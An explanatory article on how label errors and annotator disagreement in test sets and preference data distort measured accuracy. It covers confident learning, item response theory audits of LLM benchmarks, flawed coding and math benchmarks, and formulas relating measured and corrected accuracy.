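# Label errors, annotator disagreement and the limits of measured accuracy

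## What does a test score compare a model with?

Machine-learning developers usually test a model by giving it items it was not trained on, comparing each output with a stored label, and reporting the share that match. An item might be a photograph, labelled with the name of the object it shows, or a question with two candidate answers, labelled with the one a person preferred. The share of matches is the model's measured accuracy. People commonly read it as the share of items the model gets right, which holds only if the labels are right. Standard test sets contain errors, and people who compare AI responses often disagree about which is better, so a model can lose marks for a good output and gain them for a bad one.

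### Where test labels come from

A developer normally builds the training set and the test set together, by collecting a pool of items, paying annotators to label them all under one set of instructions, and splitting the pool at random. A learning algorithm adjusts the model using the larger part, the training set, and never uses the rest, the held-out test set. Statisticians describe the two sets as samples from one distribution, meaning that they contain the same kinds of items with the same kinds of labels, apart from differences due to chance.

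The split guards against memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training answers would do well on the training set and badly on the held-out items. A good held-out score is therefore fair evidence that the model will do well on further items from the same source, provided that the same process labels them too. If annotators mistook one coyote in twenty for a dog before the data was split, that error appears in both sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) note in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that people often consider test labels correct as long as they come from the same distribution as the training set, and they call this a fallacy. A shared distribution makes the test labels representative of the training labels, including their errors. Some developers make a separate effort to label the test set more carefully, and then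 the two sets of labels differ.

### Three things a model can fit

The recorded label is the label in the dataset, right or wrong. The adjudicated label is the one experts or several annotators settle on after careful review. If the two differ, the dataset contains a label error. Intended behaviour is what the developer wants the model to do.

Northcutt and colleagues define two kinds of accuracy. Original accuracy, which is the same as measured accuracy, uses the labels as they stand in the dataset. Corrected accuracy is calculated after human reviewers have replaced the labels they identified as wrong and dropped the items on which they could not settle on one right label. They consider corrected accuracy the better guide to performance in use, and point out that practitioners normally see only original accuracy. Corrected labels can still be wrong, and in a few cases all five of their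 reviewers agreed on a wrong correction.

The stored label, the adjudicated label and the developer's intended behaviour can all differ on a single example. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to clean a bathroom with bleach and vinegar together. Response A says the mixture is safe and cleans better than either liquid alone. Response B says the fumes may sting a little, so the user should open a window first. A hurried annotator picks A because it is clear and to the point, and the dataset stores "A preferred". Two reviewers who have time to check pick B because it at least mentions a hazard, and the adjudicated label is "B preferred". The developer wants neither response. Bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas, so the intended behaviour is to tell the user not to mix them.

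The reviewers correctly chose the less bad of the two responses on their form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is incorrect. If a developer had paid for adjudicated labels, a model that ranks B above A would get full marks on this pair, even though B is dangerous advice.

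The hurried annotator's choice is also plausible. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models respond to prompts under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the three researchers carefully marked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true rate. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive responses and fewer in unassertive ones. In a separate experiment, other crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a factual error lowered a response's rating far less than a refusal to answer did. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, and their models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may well have changed, but the bleach example depends only on its direction.

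### Carelessness, judgement and shared mistakes

Annotator disagreement means that different people gave the same item different labels. Some of it comes from carelessness, such as misreading an instruction or clicking the wrong label, but some of it involves no mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts preference data with the labels in a mathematical dataset. A preference is a judgement made under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may differ because one puts accuracy first and the other puts brevity or warmth first.

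The labels alone seldom show which of these happened. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines a label as an error if the annotator's reason for it was invalid, and as legitimate variation if the reason was valid. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, marked whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, each annotator judged everyone's explanations, including their own, without names attached. The study counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it still judged their own explanation valid.

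In one pair, the first sentence was that newspaper preprints can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "open" because the first sentence gives no upper limit. One chose "true" and one chose "false", and both rejected their own explanations on the second reading. Yet two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for "false". Under the rule that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used, "false" is an error, but a majority vote of the other annotators would have kept it. An adjudicated label therefore depends partly on the adjudication rule, which is one reason to distinguish it from the truth.

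Annotators did not stand by 221 of their 1,933 explanations, about 11%. After the researchers removed those, the items still had 1.5 different labels on average. Carelessness therefore explained only part of the disagreement. Neither figure applies to an ordinary dataset, because the researchers chose items from a collection on which earlier annotators had already disagreed.

Better training, clearer guidelines and a better interface reduce carelessness, as Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. These measures don't remove honest differences of judgement, and Xu and colleagues argue that nobody should try to. Their argument is about values as much as data, and a developer who wants one fixed policy may reject it. It is harder to dismiss their factual complaint that major public preference datasets hold either one annotator's choice or a single consensus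 label, which isn't enough to tell a mistake from a minority view.

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, warns that all the annotators of an item may agree and still be wrong, because common biases in human reasoning affect them alike. For example, annotators who see a text in isolation may rate it too highly because they don't think of better alternatives. Adding annotators does not correct a shared bias. If most people mistake confidence for knowledge, five annotators will choose the bleach-and-vinegar answer as readily as one.

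### Preference pairs and reward models

Developers use comparisons like the bleach example for training as well as testing. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label showing which response a person preferred. Annotators often mark their choice on a graded scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. As Lambert describes, developers then commonly reduce this mark to a binary label, which discards the strength of the preference.

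Developers train a reward model on preference pairs to give any response a score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses or to train other language models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The pairs contain choices and no scores, so training needs a formula to link the two. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from their match results. Give each response a positive strength, and let the probability that A wins be A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, and the probability becomes

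P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. No label on the bleach pair can therefore convey that both responses are bad. A reward model can learn that only from comparisons with a better response.

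Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the recorded choice. Suppose the reward model scores B one point above A. If the recorded label is B, the penalty is 0.31. If a careless annotator recorded A, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the wrong answer. Over many similar pairs, the scores settle where the formula reproduces the split in the labels. If people choose one kind of response 70% of the time, the penalty is lowest when that kind leads by about 0.85 points, whether the other 30% of choices were mistakes or sincere preferences.

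Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula from three assumptions. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between the two biases varies at random around zero, following a bell-shaped curve called the logistic. A bias that most annotators share does not centre on zero, and training then builds it into the scores as if it were quality. Sun and colleagues add that annotators typically compare any given response only once. The training data therefore seldom contain a 70 to 30 split on a single pair, and the reward model has to estimate the split from similar texts.

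If all the rejected responses are obviously bad, a reward model may learn crude preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Held-out pairs from the same source would be just as easy, so the model would still score well on them.

The usual test score for a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher, by any margin. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, uses this measure. Random guessing gets 50% on average, no matter how many labels are wrong. A score of 75% is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement with the labels. The chance level also depends on the test format. Most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compare one good response with three bad ones, which lowers the chance level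 for those items to 25%.

Labels in such benchmarks can also come from language models. For their factual questions, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each response separately, kept the verdicts on which both agreed, and checked a sample by hand. Like any other recorded labels, these can be wrong, because two language models, like two people, can make the same mistake.

### Agreement between annotators

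The agreement rate is the probability that two annotators give the same item the same label. Suppose two people judge the same 100 preference pairs. Both choose the left-hand response on 45 pairs and the right-hand one on 30, and they differ on the other 25. Their agreement rate is 75%.

Some of that agreement would have come about by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for it:

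κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own overall frequencies but chose without regard to the item. Suppose one annotator chose "left" on 55 of 100 pairs and the other on 60. By chance, both would choose "left" on 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of pairs and both "right" on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%, so p_e is 51%. With 75% observed agreement, kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

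Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Two moderators who each mark 90% of comments as harmless at random will agree on 82% of them, and their kappa is 0. With preference pairs shown in random left-right order, annotators would agree about half the time by chance, so kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one.

Neither number measures correctness. Annotators who all fall for the same confident falsehood have a high agreement rate and a high kappa.

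### Floors and ceilings

Annotator disagreement limits measured accuracy, and researchers state the limit in two ways. The accuracy ceiling is the highest expected measured accuracy that a predictor can reach when it sees only the item. The error floor is one minus the ceiling. If annotators would split 70 to 30 on an item, and the recorded label is one annotator's choice, drawn at random, a predictor does best by outputting the majority choice. That choice matches the recorded label 70% of the time, so the ceiling on that item is 70% and the floor is 30%.

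The ceiling is an expected value, so a model can score above it by luck on a small test set. It applies only to matches with the recorded labels and does not limit how closely a model can fit the intended behaviour.

A developer who sees only a measured accuracy of 90% thus cannot tell how often the model behaves as intended. The model may behave as intended on every item while a tenth of the labels are wrong. It may fail on a tenth of the items while every label is right. Or part of its score may come from repeating the annotators' mistakes.

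## How many labels in standard test sets are wrong, and how do we know?

Large test sets hold tens of thousands of items or more, so researchers who count label errors rarely review them all. They usually have a model pick out suspicious items and pay people to check those. The estimate depends on which items the reviewers saw and what they counted as an error, and estimates for the same dataset can differ severalfold.

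Northcutt and colleagues made the first systematic count of label errors across many datasets, using ten of the most-cited public ones (six of images, three of text and one of sound clips). Few of these datasets were labelled by people who studied each item at length. The builders of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, searched the web for images matching a word, then asked crowdworkers whether each image contained the thing the word named. QuickDraw comes from an online game, and each drawing is labelled with the word the player was told to draw, even if they drew something else. IMDB is a set of film reviews, labelled positive if the reviewer gave the film at least 7 out of 10 and negative for 4 or less. A lukewarm review with a score of 7 therefore counts as positive, even if most readers would hesitate.

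### How confident learning finds suspicious labels

The search method, confident learning, compares each item's recorded label with the probabilities that a classifier trained on the same kind of data assigns to each possible label. These predictions must be out-of-sample, meaning that the classifier did not train on the item it is predicting. For most of the datasets, Northcutt and colleagues trained a classifier on the training set and then continued training on the test set using cross-validation. They split the test set into parts, trained on all but one, predicted the part left out, and repeated this until every item had a prediction.

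A classifier may be habitually surer about some classes than others, so a single cut-off for "confident" would treat the classes unequally. Confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class j:

t_j = the average probability of j over all items whose recorded label is j

An item counts as a confident member of class j if its probability for j reaches t_j. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, it counts only towards the most probable of those classes.

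The next step is a table of recorded labels against apparent true labels. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images labelled "dog" and 500 labelled "coyote". Of the "dog" images, 720 count as confident dogs, 80 as confident coyotes, and 200 reach neither threshold. The method scales the counts up so that they add to 1,000 again, which gives 900 dogs and 100 coyotes. Of the "coyote" images, 380 count as coyotes and 20 as dogs, which scale up to 475 and 25. Dividing everything by 1,500 gives an estimate of the joint distribution, meaning the share of all images with each combination of recorded and true label:

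| | Truly dog | Truly coyote |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as dog | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Recorded as coyote | 1.7% | 31.7% |

The two cells in which the labels differ add up to 8.3%, or 125 images.

That number fixes how many images to flag but not which ones. For this, the method computes a margin for every image:

margin = probability of the recorded label − highest probability of any other label

An image labelled "dog" has a margin of −0.75 if the classifier assigns a probability of 10% to "dog" and 85% to "coyote". The method flags the 125 images with the lowest margins.

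The calculation assumes that the chance of a mislabelling depends only on the true class. It can account for tigers being mistaken for cheetahs more often than for CD players, but it ignores that a blurred tiger is harder to label than a sharp one. The classifier also makes errors. It wrongly flagged the labels of a photograph that showed only part of an old sewing machine and of an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit. It can also miss label errors, most obviously where it has learned the annotators' mistake and so gives the wrong label a high probability.

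Five crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, therefore checked each flagged item independently. They saw the item beside clear examples of two classes, the recorded one and the one the classifier predicted, in random order and without being told which was which. They then chose one class, the other, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the recorded label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it. The checks cost about $1,600 across all the datasets and took roughly five seconds per image.

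### The error rates in ten datasets

QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews have millions of items, so the workers checked only a random sample of those flagged, and the rates below are extrapolated from that sample.

| Dataset | Contents | Items | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
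| 20news | newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 classes | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
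| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |

The average error rate across the ten datasets is 3.3%, or 2.6% without QuickDraw. Datasets with simple classes or careful human checking tended to have fewer errors than those that relied on automatic collection.

Northcutt and colleagues present 3.3% as a lower bound, because they treated every unflagged item as correctly labelled. But their method can also overcount errors, because it counts a label as wrong if it wins fewer than three votes, even when no other label wins three. In IMDB, they counted 725 film reviews as errors, but no answer won a majority for 552 of them. Workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the test set. Most of IMDB's 2.9% error rate is therefore annotator disagreement over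 reviews that people find hard to classify.

The 2,916 images behind ImageNet's 5.83% error rate divide in a similar way. The workers agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 images, decided that both labels fitted 597 and that neither fitted 293, and reached no majority on the other 598. If only the images with an agreed replacement label count as errors, ImageNet's rate falls to 2.9%.

### What experts found among the unflagged images

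To estimate the true error rate rather than a lower bound, someone must also check items that the classifier did not flag. Northcutt and two colleagues did this for ImageNet with an experienced data labeller, reviewing one flagged and one unflagged image from each class. The classifier had flagged nothing in 66 classes, so they reviewed 1,934 images in total. The reviewers did not know which images were flagged. They looked up unfamiliar species and objects, and spent an average of 67 seconds on each image. At least two reviewers judged each image separately. They agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion.

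Experts found label errors in 41% of the flagged images, and crowdworkers in 42% once images without a majority are left out. But the experts more often rejected both the recorded label and the classifier's. For one image labelled "tick", the classifier predicted "scorpion" and the crowdworkers accepted that, though the animal was a camel spider. A quick check therefore tends to replace some wrong labels with other wrong labels.

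The experts found errors in 160 (16%) of the 1,000 unflagged images. The classifier had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, so errors in unflagged images would affect about 14% of the whole set. Adding the original 6% gives the estimate of about 20% that Northcutt and colleagues report.

People often repeat the 20% figure without mentioning that 91 of the 160 errors were images that fitted both the recorded label and the classifier's alternative. A photograph of a desk may show both a keyboard and a mouse, but the dataset allows only one label per image. The original annotators were asked only whether the image contained the named object, and were told to ignore clutter and other objects, so their answers for these 91 images were correct. Of the other images, 37 fitted neither label and only 32 had a clear replacement.

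Extrapolating the experts' counts to all of ImageNet gives an error rate of about 9% if multi-label images are not counted as errors, and about 5% if only images with one clear replacement label are counted. These are rough estimates based on one or two images per class, but they differ from 20% by far more than any plausible sampling error. The 20% figure is much too high as an estimate of how many labels are false. It is closer to the share of images on which the scoring can be unfair, because a model that answers "mouse" for the desk is marked wrong for a correct answer.

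Some ImageNet labels cannot usefully be called right or wrong. The list of classes includes "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, twice under different numbers, so an annotator could identify the object correctly and still disagree with the dataset.

### Using many models instead of one classifier

Confident learning needs a classifier fitted to the dataset, so it suits photographs in fixed classes better than questions for language models. Language-model benchmarks offer another kind of evidence, because dozens of models of very different strength have already answered the same questions. Stronger models should match a recorded answer more often than weaker ones if it is right, and less often if it is wrong.

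Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a test. They collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four benchmarks consist of preference comparisons: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 (which Land helped to build), RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are factual multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K.

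Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it serves to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the probability that a model matches the recorded answer to an item is

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, and the other four parameters describe the item. Its difficulty is b, and a determines how sharply the probability changes around that difficulty. Very weak models match the recorded answer with probability c, often by guessing, and very strong models match it with probability d. For a sound item, d should be close to 1, even if the item is hard and so has a high b.

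Land and Bikel first dropped 1,822 items that could not help the fit, mostly because every generative model had given the same answer. They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which success roughly followed the models' overall ranking, so that suspicious items would not distort the ability scale. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. With d at 1, the curve can only rise with ability. With d at 0, it can only fall. The item's score is the difference in how well the two curves explain the actual answers:

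Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a standard measure of fit. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better, so that greater ability goes with rejecting the recorded answer. This was the case for 874 items, about 5% of those fitted.

In one high-scoring item, the user requests a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, whose code reads like the script of a play. The response recorded as better contains code in Brainfuck, a different language whose commands are single punctuation marks, while the response recorded as worse uses the play format that Shakespeare requires, with Romeo and Juliet as characters.

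To measure how often the score is right, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, read each item along with arguments from up to three strong models on each side, and classify the recorded label as correct, wrong or subjective. Leaving aside the subjective items, GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 highest-scoring labels as wrong. Across all 874 items with a positive score, it classified 81% of the labels as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% for the other items.

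The 95% figure covers only the 200 most suspicious items, so it can't be used as an overall error rate. If 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the rest are wrong or subjective, as the other two figures suggest, then roughly 6% to 7% of all fitted items are. The errors are also spread very unevenly. RM-Bench supplied 596 of the 874 flagged items, and 32% of the fitted items in its hardest chat subset were flagged, compared with fewer than 1% of the GSM8K items.

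A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the recorded answer, does nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Most of the evidence therefore comes from these disagreements, and the item-response curves mainly improve the order in which items are reviewed.

### Where the wrong answers came from

Land and Bikel read the flagged items themselves and found that many of the labels came from a mechanical rule. RM-Bench contains each response in a short, a detailed and a formatted style. Its hardest pairs test whether a reward model prefers style to substance by setting a short, good response against a formatted one with a deliberate flaw. But some of the short responses have lost their substance. One prompt asks for a program that finds the elements common to two arrays. The response labeled as the winner restates the task in one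 sentence and contains no code, while the loser contains a working program.

One could defend RM-Bench by arguing that the rule is deliberate, and that a short answer without a falsehood should beat a long answer with one. This is reasonable when the short answer still answers the question, but not when it is a one-sentence "program". Between those cases, the judgment depends on how much a reviewer thinks a small factual error should count against an answer.

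Other errors came from older datasets. One GSM8K question asks how many apples Marin and his neighbour Nancy eat in 30 days if they each eat four a day. The recorded answer is 150, as if Nancy ate only one a day. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options in the multiple-choice version.

Converting a question to a new format can also introduce an error. JudgeBench contains a question about the path of prey dropped by a hawk, whose original answer, 209.1 metres, was correct. The builders of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, gave the question ten options and recorded the answer as 198.7. JudgeBench then copied that answer into a pair of responses, both of which are wrong. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider pattern in MMLU-Pro, which used language models to write extra wrong options to make the test harder. Some questions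 ended up with implausible options or several correct answers. The paper's audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks mainly counts flaws in the questions, such as unclear wording, so its percentages are not rates of wrong labels.

The remaining flagged items had no single best answer. In another GSM8K question, James hires a carriage for four hours. The first hour is free, the next costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, he pays $105. If the third and fourth hours cost $30 each, he pays $75, the recorded answer. Most models answered $105. Land and Bikel consider that reading more natural, but they classed the item as subjective because the wording allows both.

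### How far to trust a model as referee

The main weakness of the item-response audit is that GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts behind the 95%. When strong models disagreed with a label, GPT-5.4 read their arguments and decided whether they were right. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, but removing its answers left the ranking almost unchanged, so the score barely depends on them. However, if current models tend to make the same mistake, the panel and GPT-5.4 will probably both make it.

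Results from a related task suggest some caution about using models as referees. Balepur and colleagues compared language models with human annotators at spotting badly written multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 agreed with the humans 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. These figures don't give an error rate for the audit, because GPT-5.4 is a newer model and deciding whether an answer is correct is a different task.

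Human review offers some support. Land and Bikel read every item with a score above 0.05, except those in GPQA, and confirmed that GPT-5.4 detects many real failures. They also found that it sometimes endorsed a recorded label when "subjective" would have been more accurate. The most telling cases are 27 items left out of the fit because every generative model had rejected the recorded answer. Land and Bikel judged 22 of these labels to be wrong and 5 subjective.

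GPQA Diamond shows how the method can fail. Its questions are too specialised for non-experts to check, so Land and Bikel assumed that all its labels were correct. Six of its 165 fitted items still had positive scores. On such questions, weak models guess almost at random while stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong option, as the question writers intended non-experts to do. A mislabelled item produces the same pattern. Some of the six labels may be wrong, but the models' answers alone cannot show whether they are. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high score as a reason to review an item, not to change its label.

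### Developers' audits of coding tests

In a coding benchmark, the model changes a program, and automatic tests determine whether the change counts as correct. The tests serve as the label, and they are wrong if they reject a correct solution or accept a faulty one.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks from real software projects, which human reviewers had already screened once. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported a new audit of 138 of them. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, so they would fail many working programs.

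The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a task with faulty tests is much more likely to end up in that group. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Those are unlikely to include many overly strict tests, since o3 passed them reliably, but they could include many tests that accept faulty programs.

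OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, which would be roughly 220 of the 731 tasks in the public version. The 30% refers to the whole benchmark, so it is not comparable with the 59.4%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI attributes the problem to tests that software developers wrote to verify one particular change in their own project, not to set general requirements for anyone solving the same problem.

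OpenAI has an interest in these results, because its own models lose marks on broken tasks. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an outside audit of the full set that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, somewhat below OpenAI's figure for broken tasks. These tasks had ambiguous descriptions or tests that were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen, which a model could only guess or remember. The stricter standard of "unsolvable" rather than "broken" may partly explain the lower figure.

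### FrontierMath and the limits of expert checking

Errors were found in FrontierMath even though it used neither crowdworkers nor reused software tests, which are obvious sources of error. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians, who wrote new problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem, and a program checks the model's final answer. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* and reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch later knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe.

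Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350. The hardest group, 50 research-level problems, had a similar error rate, with 12 corrected and 7 removed.

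The 42% covers the whole benchmark, so it isn't a result of selection, which explains much of the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. But Epoch AI counts all corrected problems together, whether the fault was a wrong answer, an unclear question or an error in the checking program, so the share with a wrong recorded answer may be smaller.

A rise from 5% to 42% is too large to be chance in any reasonably sized subsample. The difficulty of checking the problems is a more likely cause than the growth of the benchmark since the first reviews, though the added problems may have been worse. A second reviewer who has a few hours for a problem that took a specialist days will probably follow the written solution and look for gaps. That can miss an error that shows up only when someone solves the problem independently and gets a different answer. By 2026, models could attempt many of the problems independently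 at little cost. This approach will miss a problem on which the model and the mathematician made the same mistake, so the corrected version may still contain some errors.

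## How do wrong test labels change a model's score?

The effect of wrong test labels on a model's score depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the model makes mistakes on the same items. If label errors and model mistakes are unrelated, a short formula converts measured accuracy into corrected accuracy. If they are related, the label error rate gives only a range for the corrected accuracy, and correcting the labels may reverse the ranking of two models.

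### Independent errors with two classes

Take a test with two possible labels, such as "left" and "right" for preference pairs. Let e be the share of wrong labels, A the model's corrected accuracy and M its measured accuracy. The model matches the recorded label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. If label errors are independent, meaning no more likely where the model errs than elsewhere, the probabilities multiply:

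M = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

A perfect model has A = 1 and scores 1 − e. Solving for A gives

A = (M − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 6% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 80% corresponds to a corrected 84.1%, and a measured 90% to 95.5%. Measured accuracy is therefore too low for every model that beats chance, and the gap is largest for the most accurate models.

The corrected accuracy is sensitive to e, the share of test labels that are wrong. A measured 94% corresponds to 96.8% if e is 3% and to 100% if e is 6%. If e is 8%, the formula gives 102.4%, which is impossible, so either the estimate of e is too high, the errors are not independent, or the model's score was high by chance.

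With more than two classes, the model and the label can both be wrong and still disagree. If the model and the annotators each spread their mistakes evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, the second term becomes (1 − A)e/(K − 1). For 1,000 classes this term is close to zero, and A is close to M/(1 − e). But people and image classifiers both tend to confuse similar classes, which is a good reason to doubt that their errors are independent.

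### What the error rate guarantees by itself

On an item with a right label, matching the recorded label and matching the adjudicated label are the same thing. The two accuracies can therefore differ only on the mislabelled items, which make up a share e of the test:

|M − A| ≤ e

This holds for any number of classes and any pattern of errors. Suppose a two-class test has 1,000 items, 60 of them mislabelled, and a model scores 94%. That score fits very different models:

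| Wrong labels matched | Right labels matched | Measured accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 940 of 940 | 94% | 100% |
| 30 of 60 | 910 of 940 | 94% | 94% |
| 60 of 60 | 880 of 940 | 94% | 88% |

The independence formula gives the first row, but the score alone doesn't establish that this row is the right one. In the last row, the model repeats all 60 of the annotators' mistakes and makes 60 others of its own.

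A model that scores above 94% on this test must have matched some wrong labels, because only 940 of the 1,000 labels are right. At 97%, it must have matched at least 30 of the 60 wrong ones. Each of those matches is a wrong answer, so above 94%, a higher score lowers the highest accuracy the model could have on corrected labels. That maximum falls from 100% at a score of 94% to 96% at a score of 98%. A model that scores 100% has a corrected accuracy of exactly 94%. A new model that scores 98% would therefore rank above one that scores 94% on a leaderboard, even though only the lower-scoring model could be perfect.

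The proof depends on an accurate value for e, the share of labels that are wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong instead of 6%, a score of 95% would not prove that the model had matched any wrong labels. The rule suits ImageNet poorly, because the 6% of labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as errors include some that do fit the image, and a model that matches one of those has not made a mistake.

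### Ranking models on a noisy test

A natural reply is that benchmarks serve mainly to compare models, and a test that marks everyone down can still put them in the right order. Under independent errors this is correct. For two models on the same two-class test, subtracting one formula from the other gives

M₁ − M₂ = (1 − 2e)(A₁ − A₂)

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, the better model still has the higher expected score. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a version of this in *Don't Label Twice*. But wrong labels shrink the gap between the models' expected scores, which makes it harder to tell from chance. Chance variation in the measured gap falls with the square root of the number of items, so a gap half as large takes four times as many items to detect. In general, a test in which a share e of the labels are wrong needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many items as one with clean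 labels.

| Share of wrong labels | A 2-point gap becomes | Items needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.88 points | 1.13 times |
| 6% | 1.76 points | 1.29 times |
| 10% | 1.60 points | 1.56 times |
| 20% | 1.20 points | 2.78 times |
| 30% | 0.80 points | 6.25 times |

At the error rates of most well-known test sets, independent label errors interfere only slightly with ranking models. Dorner and Hardt go further and conclude, against common practice, that a benchmark builder with a fixed labeling budget does better to collect one label each for many items than to collect several per item and take a majority vote. Suppose each annotator is wrong 20% of the time. A majority vote among three cuts the error rate to 10.4%, which makes the expected gap between two models 1.32 times as large. Spending the same budget on three times as many items instead reduces the random error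 in that gap by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt prove the result for large budgets, and in a numerical search of more than four billion combinations of settings, they found single labels best in every case.

That advice applies only to ranking. A builder who follows it here gets a test on which a perfect model scores 80%, which is badly misleading if read as the share of correct answers.

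Dorner and Hardt also work out when the order reverses. Items on which two models give the same answer can't separate them, so only their disagreements count. Let D_b be the share of items that only the better model gets right, and D_w the share that only the worse model gets right. Let q_b and q_w be the shares of right labels within those two groups. The expected measured gap is

M_b − M_w = (2q_b − 1)D_b − (2q_w − 1)D_w

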